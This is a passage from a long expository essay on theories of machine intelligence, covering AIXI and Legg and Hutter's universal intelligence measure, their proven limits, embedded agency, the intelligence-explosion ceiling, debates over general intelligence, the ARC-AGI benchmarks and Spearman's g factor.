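- The Σ before it adds up the weights of all programs that respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Turns 1 to k − 1 have already happened, so any program that gets them wrong drops out. This is how AIXI learns.
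- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ(or) averages over everything the world might send back in that turn.
- Each "max" assumes that AIXI will take the best action available in that turn, given what it has seen by then. The maximising and averaging alternate, much as a chess player considers a move, the possible replies and the best answer to each reply.
- "Arg max" means that the result is the action itself rather than its value.

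Suppose that AIXI can press a left or a right button and that the same two programs of 10 and 15 bits remain. In both, the left button pays 0.5 every time. The right button always pays 0 in the shorter program and 1 in the longer one. If only one turn is left, AIXI presses left, because right is worth 1/33 on average. With 100 turns left, always pressing left would earn 50. Trying the right button once and then using whichever is better would earn 49.5 with probability 32/33 and 100 with probability 1/33, for an average of about 51. AIXI therefore tries the right button, as it would whenever more than 32 turns remain. Its formula has no separate term for curiosity, and it explores when it expects to have enough turns left to benefit.

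### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same ideas into a measure of intelligence. They first define intelligence in words, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ in E) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The set E contains every computable environment μ in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of these expected rewards, with more weight given to simpler environments.

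By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with an agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This agent would lose every game of chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. An agent with a longer memory scores higher still, as does one that plans ahead. In one of their test environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. An agent that considers only the next turn would stay at the bottom.

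The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some preference for simplicity is hard to avoid because the weights of infinitely many environments must add up to a finite total. Beyond some level of complexity, nearly all environments must therefore have very little weight. But this doesn't show that each additional bit of complexity should halve an environment's weight.

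No one can calculate the score exactly either, because it depends on K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that this makes it difficult to turn the definition into a practical test.

### What is proved about AIXI

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence of any agent, as long as the score uses the same reference machine. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since AIXI maximises expected reward under the same weights. Hutter also proved that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour. For example, if AIXI always presses the left of two buttons, it will eventually know what rewards that button gives, but it may never learn what the other button gives.

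AIXI does not always end up behaving as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. In 2009, Hutter wrote that AIXI would be a universal model of an optimal agent if the theorems about prediction and decision carried over to the combination of the two, but to a large extent they don't. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reviews the results. Laurent Orseau had shown that in some computable environments AIXI never reaches optimal behaviour, even in the long run. Tor Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no agent can reach it in every computable environment, if optimal behaviour means that the shortfall in expected reward eventually vanishes for good.

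Hutter showed early on that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, including one that does nothing. If a second policy ever acts differently from the first, there is an environment that gives the first full reward from that point on and the second none, so the second cannot do at least as well everywhere.

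An agent can meet a weaker standard, in which the *average* shortfall shrinks to zero, if it explores much more than AIXI does. Lattimore designed such an agent, called BayesExp, but it has to try actions it knows are very likely to be disastrous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, since every policy may do equally badly there, leaving it no shortfall. It's doubtful that anyone would call this intelligent, and Leike and Hutter leave open what a better standard would be.

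### A reference machine can make AIXI refuse to explore

Before AIXI has much experience, its choices depend mainly on the starting weights, which depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that this can go badly wrong. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, there is a possible world that is like the ordinary one as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Some reference machines can run this world with a very short program and therefore give it a large weight.

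Suppose the threatening world gets 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture of worlds gets 1%. Pressing right is then worth at most 1% of the maximum reward, because the threatening world gives no reward after that. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left unless it expects to earn less than about 1% of the maximum that way. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because both worlds look identical as long as it presses left. Leike and Hutter call these starting weights a dogmatic prior.

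AIXI can follow a bad policy. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will get a third of the bits right when it could get half by guessing. Other agents that learn by updating probabilities have the same weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, extends the proof to more classes of environments.

The intelligence score is just as easy to manipulate. Suppose a reference machine gives 99.9% of the weight to a world in which one first action leads to the full reward forever and the other leads to none. Every policy then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. The choice of machine can put a given AIXI at the bottom of the scale, or bring a policy of doing nothing arbitrarily close to the top. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

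The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Legg and Hutter say that the translator between two reasonable machines will be short, so the choice of machine should matter little. This defence works well for prediction, because if a switch of machines makes the true program 20 bits longer, Solomonoff's predictor can make at most 20 more mistakes before the data correct the bias.

It works much less well for AIXI and for the intelligence score. A difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. A translator of 100 characters has about 800 bits, so the weights that two machines assign to the same environment could differ by a factor of more than 10²⁴⁰ even with a translator that short. AIXI can correct such a bias only if it explores, and the bias may stop it from exploring. The score is never corrected, because it is a sum over the starting weights and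 uses no data.

Requiring a short translator would not reliably exclude dogmatic machines either. In the example with the 1% threshold, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer, because it has to describe the ordinary machine and the protected policy, but a policy like "always press left" has a short description.

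Nobody would choose a dogmatic machine except to make this point. In an ordinary programming language, a world in which the right button leads to ruin should be about as easy to write as one in which it leads to paradise, so the two would roughly cancel out. AIXI might therefore behave sensibly on most machines that people would consider natural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another and seeking a stable average over all of them, but he proved that no such average exists.

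### Approximations

AIXI is incomputable for the same reason as K. In 2012, Hutter called it "limit-computable", meaning that a program could output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, although nobody could tell when it had settled. But in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that exact AIXI may be harder to compute than that, and that limit-computability may hold only for choosing actions that are nearly the best.

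Planning would be impossible in practice even if someone knew K. With two actions and two possible observations per turn, the next 100 turns could go in about 10⁶⁰ ways.

Hutter's earlier book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a computable version called AIXItl. It considers every policy that a program of at most l bits can carry out in at most t steps per turn, and performs at least as well as any other agent within the same limits. It needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per turn. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, and each policy runs in a microsecond, one turn takes about 40 quadrillion years.

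*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first version of AIXI that could run in a reasonable time. The agent, which Hutter calls MC-AIXI-CTW, simplifies AIXI in two ways. It considers only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs, and combines these rules efficiently using a technique called context tree weighting. It also samples possible futures at random, a technique from computer Go, instead of examining every one. The agent learned by trial and error to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman, without knowing the rules.

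These results showed that the theory could lead to working programs, but such an agent can't learn a pattern its short-memory rules can't express. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games in this way. Neural networks later came much closer to doing that than any direct approximation of AIXI. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) still teach both of the agent's techniques in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and call AIXI the "theoretical gold standard" for intelligent behaviour. That seems right if a gold standard is something to compare other agents with, but since the 2015 results one also has to specify AIXI's reference machine.

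### An agent outside its own world

In the AIXI formula, the world is a program that receives the agent's actions as input. The agent is not part of that program, and nothing in the world can change how it makes decisions. Wyeth and Hutter compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but knows that nothing in the game can alter their brain. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict. Somebody could unplug it, and it might edit its own code.

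This leads to odd decisions. For example, AIXI might take a pill that gives a large immediate reward but makes whoever takes it choose at random ever after. The formula contains a "max" for every later turn, so it assumes that AIXI will go on choosing well. AIXI could partly avoid this mistake by learning a program in which the world ignores its choices after the pill. But it cannot represent a pill that would make it think better, because the formula assumes that it already thinks perfectly.

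A second problem arises when the world contains another AIXI, because such a world is not computable and AIXI considers only computable ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the true world is then missing from AIXI's list of possibilities, so the theorems about what it will learn no longer apply. Two AIXIs playing rock-paper-scissors could each search through every program without finding one that describes the opponent.

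Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its own actions as part of the data, as if a single program produced both the actions and the world's responses. They test it in a world that repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this pattern, although a person would notice it within a few turns. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen to mislead it, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn to predict any deterministic world, whatever actions it takes.

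Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI proposed in 2015. It adds programs that can consult an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, about what other programs of the same kind will do. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it can consider worlds that contain its equals. Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as the world. It learns to predict its later actions instead of assuming that they will be the best ones. Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest by treating the agent as only a set of bits in the memory of the computer that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

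None of these proposals explains how an agent should improve itself. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it has nothing to gain from faster code or better hardware. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

### A ceiling on intelligence

If AIXI has the highest possible score, intelligence on this measure has an upper limit. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, accepts that this seems at first to rule out an intelligence explosion. He gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a faster computer can't improve a player that already never loses. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but no computer will ever be able to carry it out. He thinks the real world is more like chess, so machines could keep getting closer to the limit without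 reaching it.

Leike and Hutter show that no computable policy reaches the maximum score, but that some come as close to it as one likes. So for any machine there is a better one, and self-improvement could in principle continue forever. But the gains would have to shrink, because the scale runs only from 0 to 1. If each machine in Chalmers's series had to score at least 0.01 more than its creator, the series could have at most a hundred steps.

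A policy can get close to the maximum by following a stored table of what AIXI would do in each of the first hundred turns, after every possible history, and then doing anything. If later rewards count for little enough, this policy is nearly as intelligent as AIXI. But even with only two possible observations per turn, the table would need more than 10³⁰ entries, and nobody could work out what to put in them. So a nearly perfect computable policy exists, but a self-improving system might not be able to find it.

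The ceiling is also partly a matter of definition. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in every environment to 1, so no weighted average of rewards can exceed 1. Hutter considers stretching the scale by replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I), which turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000 and goes to infinity as I approaches 1. On this scale, a chess program that steadily approached perfect play would have a finite-time singularity. Hutter doubts that this would be a real intelligence explosion, since the program's play would hardly change near the end.

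How much room there is above humans matters more. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but says he can't rule it out. The score gives little help here, because small differences in score can hide large differences in ability. If describing the rules of chess takes 1,000 bits, even perfect chess adds no more than about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. Some difficult tasks, such as factoring ever larger numbers, have much shorter descriptions and would count for more. But a machine that far surpassed people in science and engineering might still score only slightly higher than they do. Hutter similarly suggests that a tiny advantage in score might determine which of two agents survives.

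He also expects that software agents competing for computing power would become more and more like AIXI, so an intelligence explosion might end in a society of near-AIXIs, which mathematicians could study in advance. But the original theory doesn't cover a world full of AIXIs, so reflective AIXI would be a better starting point. Ord warns that an explosion can run into other limits first, so the agents might also stop well short of the ideal. Ord also points out that even an optimal reasoner would not be omniscient. For example, AIXI could predict a fair coin no better than anyone else.

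## How a universal reasoner differs from a narrow system

AIXI is universal by definition, because its formula covers every computable environment. The word is less clear when applied to people and real machines. Writers who call a system "universal" or "general" may mean that it can run any program (computational universality), learn any regularity in some wide class (learning universality), or create any explanation (explanatory universality). A narrow system is competent only at the tasks people built or trained it for, though it usually runs on hardware that is computationally universal.

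### Running, learning and explaining

Alan Turing described the first universal machine in 1936. Given a description of any other computing machine, it can do whatever that machine does. Even a very simple system can be universal in this sense. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries defines the whole system. Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation if the row is long enough and somebody sets up the starting pattern correctly. It could play chess, but only after somebody had written a chess program and translated it into a pattern of cells, because being able to run every program doesn't help a system find a useful one.

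A universal learner finds the regularities itself. Solomonoff's predictor does this for every computable pattern, but no computer can run it. Simpler methods work for narrower classes. To guess whether a mushroom is poisonous, a program can look up the most similar mushrooms in its records and take a majority vote. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that a method of this kind, which consults more cases as its records grow, eventually gets as close as one likes to the lowest possible error rate, whatever the pattern. This may take a very long time. With 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion kinds of mushroom, and if the pattern is irregular enough, the program has to see nearly all of them. So a simple program can be a universal learner too, but it may learn very slowly.

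Explanatory universality comes from the physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) calls people "universal explainers". For Deutsch, an explanation is an account of what exists and how and why it behaves as it does, and a good one is hard to vary. The Greek myth that Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld causes winter is easy to vary, because a different goddess with a different grievance would explain winter equally well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is hard to vary because changing its details would stop it from explaining the seasons. It also implies that Australia has summer in January. A program trained only on temperature records from Athens could predict the seasons there perfectly without containing any hint that Australia's are reversed.

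Learning and explaining may be less separate than the example suggests. The shortest program that reproduces temperature records from hundreds of cities would probably contain something like the Earth's tilt, so a predictor that favours short programs might arrive at the explanation. Deutsch disagrees because he thinks explanations come from guessing and criticism and can't be extracted from data. He is right that observations never determine a single explanation, but a search through programs might still find a good one.

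### A chess engine, a person and a language model

| | Runs any program | Learns in a wide class | Creates explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Its computer does, the engine doesn't | No | No |
| Person | Yes, with paper and time | Yes, but with gaps | Yes, though perhaps not every one |
| Language model | Yes, with an external memory | Yes, mostly in training | Disputed |

An ordinary chess engine takes chess positions and returns moves, and it never learns from its games. DeepMind's AlphaZero came closer to being a universal learner, because it mastered chess, Go and shogi with one learning method. But engineers had to supply the rules of each game, and the network that learned chess can't play Go.

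People can learn a very wide range of things, including languages, trades and mathematics, but they miss some simple patterns. For example, a program a few lines long can produce digits that look random. A person could watch them for years without learning to predict the next one, even though the pattern is computable. People therefore aren't universal learners in Solomonoff's sense.

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of a word, but in 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that a model with an external memory can simulate a universal computer. It is less clear how widely such models learn. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and its answers can be checked exactly. If that is right, these models differ from people, who can reason about things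 they know little about.

The evidence about explanations is mixed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved longstanding problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. But The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, thinks models still can't learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Both claims could be true, because mathematics provides exact checks that many other fields lack.

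### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

A universal learner sounds like one that does well everywhere. Theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s show that in one sense no such learner can exist. Suppose there are two mushrooms that nobody has tested, and each is either edible (0) or poisonous (1). There are four possible answers and four possible guesses. The table gives the number of mushrooms each guess gets right:

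| Truth | Guess 00 | Guess 01 | Guess 10 | Guess 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any guess about the last two mushrooms gets one of them right on average, the same as flipping a coin. Records of the other mushrooms don't help, because if every labelling of all the mushrooms is equally likely, the four possibilities for the last two remain equally likely whatever the earlier ones turned out to be. A brilliant learner therefore does no better on average than a stupid one.

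The result depends on giving every possible labelling the same weight. Nearly all labellings are patternless, so this amounts to assuming that there is almost certainly nothing to learn. With 30 yes-or-no features, the number of possible labellings has more than 300 million digits.

So a learner can still suit a world with structure, even though the theorem rules out a best learner for all possible worlds. Suppose two mushrooms of the same species match 90% of the time. A learner that tests one and assumes the other is the same will be right 90% of the time. In a world where they match only 10% of the time, it will be right 10% of the time, so its average over both worlds is 50%. The method is still worth using in the first world. Solomonoff's predictor avoids the theorem in the same way, by giving simple worlds more weight than complicated ones.

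### Whether people are general

The computer scientist Yann LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He was attacking the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. His main example was chess, which he said people play badly because they can't remember enough possible lines of play. He had made the point more mildly in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

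Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines". He thought it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

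LeCun's side replied at greater length in February, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, limits on memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

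Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines proves little. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. His argument requires the brain to be a universal learner, which doesn't follow from its ability to run programs. He himself doesn't seem to think it follows for machines. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that today's AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

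Goldfeder and colleagues' point about the sliver is no stronger. Nearly all possible problems are like the patternless lists of mushrooms, which a learner can master only by memorising them, so failing at them doesn't show that the learner is specialised. Chess is a much better example of specialisation, because it has plenty of structure and a laptop can beat every human player. But people wrote the laptop's program, and someone who may use tools can win at chess by building an engine. Whether people count as general depends on which problems matter and which tools they may use, and neither side specifies both.

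### The case for specialised AI

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that AI should specialise. They cite the success of AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed to predict the shapes of proteins and which far outperformed earlier methods. They doubt that an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, and many large models already send different inputs to different specialised parts.

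The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour specialists, though some people cite it in support of them. Averaged over all possible worlds, a specialist performs no better than any other learner. The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions about the world, but those assumptions can be as broad as "similar things tend to behave alike".

Their other argument is that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each gets almost nothing. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but a system that learns algebra has learned something useful for physics, accounting and programming, so each further task may take little extra energy. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help. How much it helps is an empirical question, and so far it differs by field. General language models have displaced many programs built only for translating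 or summarising text, while the best-known system for protein structure is still specialised.

Some critics of generality propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns. This is an odd goal for an argument against generality, because an AI that could do all this quickly, and keep what it had learned, would be a superintelligence. They also require any good definition to be measurable, but they don't specify what makes a task useful.

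The singularity hypothesis depends little on whether the most capable systems are broad or specialised, because under Chalmers's argument a system that is good only at programming could build the others.

### Whether people lack only speed and memory

Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Hassabis, arguing that if people can create any explanation, no other mind could understand something that people could not. Another mind might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for both with computers. Deutsch thinks that believing in a gap in understanding that automation could never close means believing that part of the world is inexplicable, which he regards as little better than believing in the supernatural.

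Computational universality doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone who worked through a superintelligent physicist's program by hand would get all its answers but might not understand any of them. John Searle used a similar case, in which a man follows rules for answering questions in Chinese, to argue that no program understands anything. One can reject that conclusion and still agree that the man doesn't know Chinese. Similarly, if anything in the physics example understands physics, it is the program rather than the person working through it.

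The work would also take a long time. At one operation a second, a person would need about 32,000 years, or 400 lifetimes of 80 years, to do a trillion operations. A modern AI chip does that many in about a millisecond. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one fragment of a word, so a person would need more than 6,000 years for each fragment. A difference in speed this large affects which thoughts a mind can have at all, because no one lives long enough to finish a thought that takes 400 lifetimes.

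Deutsch answers that people should use computers. But then the computer does the work, and it is unclear how much the person understands. In 2016, three computer scientists used a supercomputer to show that if every whole number up to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, all three members of some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, will be the same colour. People know that the result is true and understand how the search worked, but the proof took up 200 terabytes, so no one could read it.

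Deutsch might say that such a proof isn't an explanation, and that somebody may yet find a short one. His claim then depends on whether every explanation breaks down into parts that a person can grasp. Scientists have often found simple laws behind complicated events, which is some evidence for his claim. But this evidence includes only things people have managed to explain, so it is a biased sample.

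Bostrom's quality superintelligence would differ from people as people do from chimpanzees. Deutsch can accept that extra time would not let a chimpanzee catch up with people and still say that no further step of that kind is possible. He compares the human step to systems for writing numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can express every whole number, so no later notation can express more of them. Explanation might have a similar threshold, with chimpanzees below it and people above. The comparison clarifies the idea but doesn't prove it, because people can write any whole number by following a rule, and there is no known rule for having the right idea.

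The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that human minds have limits of another sort, which he called cognitive closure. A mind is closed to some feature of the world if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that feature. McGinn thought people might be closed to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness. Noam Chomsky's example is a rat in a maze where the correct turns come at the prime-numbered junctions. The rat can learn many mazes, but no amount of speed or practice will let it learn this one, because it can't form the concept of a prime number.

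People might have similar gaps without noticing them. This is hard to support with an example, because anyone who could state the missing concept would already have it. People have also acquired concepts, such as curved spacetime, that were no use to their ancestors. So neither Deutsch nor McGinn has much direct evidence about what lies beyond human understanding.

Even if Deutsch is right, a mind that was only faster than ours could still be a superintelligence, because the definition concerns performance. But his view implies that people could understand what such a mind had done if they had enough time.

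### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Since universal learning can be cheap when speed doesn't matter, one way to define intelligence is by how efficiently a system learns. François Chollet, an AI researcher who is also a critic of the intelligence explosion, proposed this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, his formula is roughly:

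intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond both. Suppose two chess programs reach the same level of skill, at a difficulty of 100 and with priors worth 10. If one needs 40 units of experience, it scores 100 ÷ (10 + 40) = 2. If the other needs 990, it scores 100 ÷ (10 + 990) = 0.1. The first is twenty times as intelligent by this measure. A programmer can raise a system's skill to any level by building in more knowledge or supplying more training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

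Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Along with the definition, he published a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people acquire very early in life, such as the idea that objects persist. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. Language models did badly until they began to reason at length before answering. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

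Some of this progress may have come from practice. A laboratory can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the correct ones, millions of times over. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this has happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 reasoned that green was colour 3 and magenta was colour 6. ARC-AGI uses that code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. By Chollet's definition, such training raises skill through experience, so the score is weaker evidence of intelligence.

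### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The private games used for scoring are deliberately unlike the public examples.

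The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a typical successful human player, and thinking doesn't count as an action. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human number by the system's number and squares the result. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. Some ordinary people can solve each game on a first attempt, but an average person might not finish them all.

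| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the last two results. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off, far above its best score without the adapter. Lost memory therefore seems to explain much of what looked like poor reasoning. OpenAI had found the same in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished all six levels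 of one game once it could retain its reasoning. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

Harnesses can also contain human intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had in effect supplied a strategy, and it didn't transfer. The Decoder reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. That seems right, because a strategy for one kind of game makes a system look more general than it is. Memory is useful in any game, and human players keep theirs between turns.

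The adapter result is therefore probably the better guide to what Astra can do, while the standard result is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

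With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it won. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. These notes are at least a modest form of explanation, since Astra had to infer rules that nobody had told it and use them to plan.

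ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and goals and no randomness, while the real world is much more open-ended. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, which are closer to what an intelligence explosion would require.

The result also covers only part of Chollet's definition. Counting moves measures the experience Astra needed within each game, but not what it had learned from its training data. Nobody knows how to weigh that learning against a person's childhood and evolutionary history. The move count also leaves out computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

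## Whether there is a single general ability

Chollet's formula and Legg and Hutter's score both average a system's performance over many tasks. Any set of scores has an average, but it means little if the scores aren't correlated. A system that is good at mathematics and bad at conversation could have the same average as one with the opposite strengths. A common objection to the singularity hypothesis is that "intelligence" refers to many such abilities, which need not improve together. If so, it is unclear what would increase in an intelligence explosion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless systems can be ranked from less to more intelligent.

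### The objection

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. He thinks people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses near the high end and future machines beyond them. If that were right, scientists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but they have no measurement for doing so. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects AI to branch into many kinds of mind with different strengths.

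Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Legg and Hutter, judge intelligence by how well a system achieves goals in various environments. But they argue that there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list and weight them. Someone could use one list and set of weights to calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable choice would give a very different figure. Humans would do badly on many possible lists, since they can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

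Thorstad also cites two commentators on Chalmers, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, as doubting the concept of general intelligence, but their main arguments seem to be about other things. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), an overview of the commentaries, reports that Nunn finds intelligence hard to define because information depends on its context. *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (Prinz, 2013) objects that Chalmers's reasoning would imply that the singularity already exists.

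Different abilities can still rise together. Height and weight are different quantities, but taller people are usually heavier. Listing distinct abilities is therefore not enough to support the objection, which also requires those abilities to vary more or less independently, and in humans they don't.

### Why human test scores rise together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. Later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests. The table shows what it looks like. The numbers are invented, but their size is realistic:

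| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

A correlation of 1 means that people's scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together. Every correlation here is positive.

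Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, which he called g. Factor analysis is a method for finding a hidden quantity that could account for all the correlations at once. A test's loading is its correlation with that quantity. If nothing else connects two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. In this table, loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for shape puzzles and 0.5 for digit recall reproduce all six correlations. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

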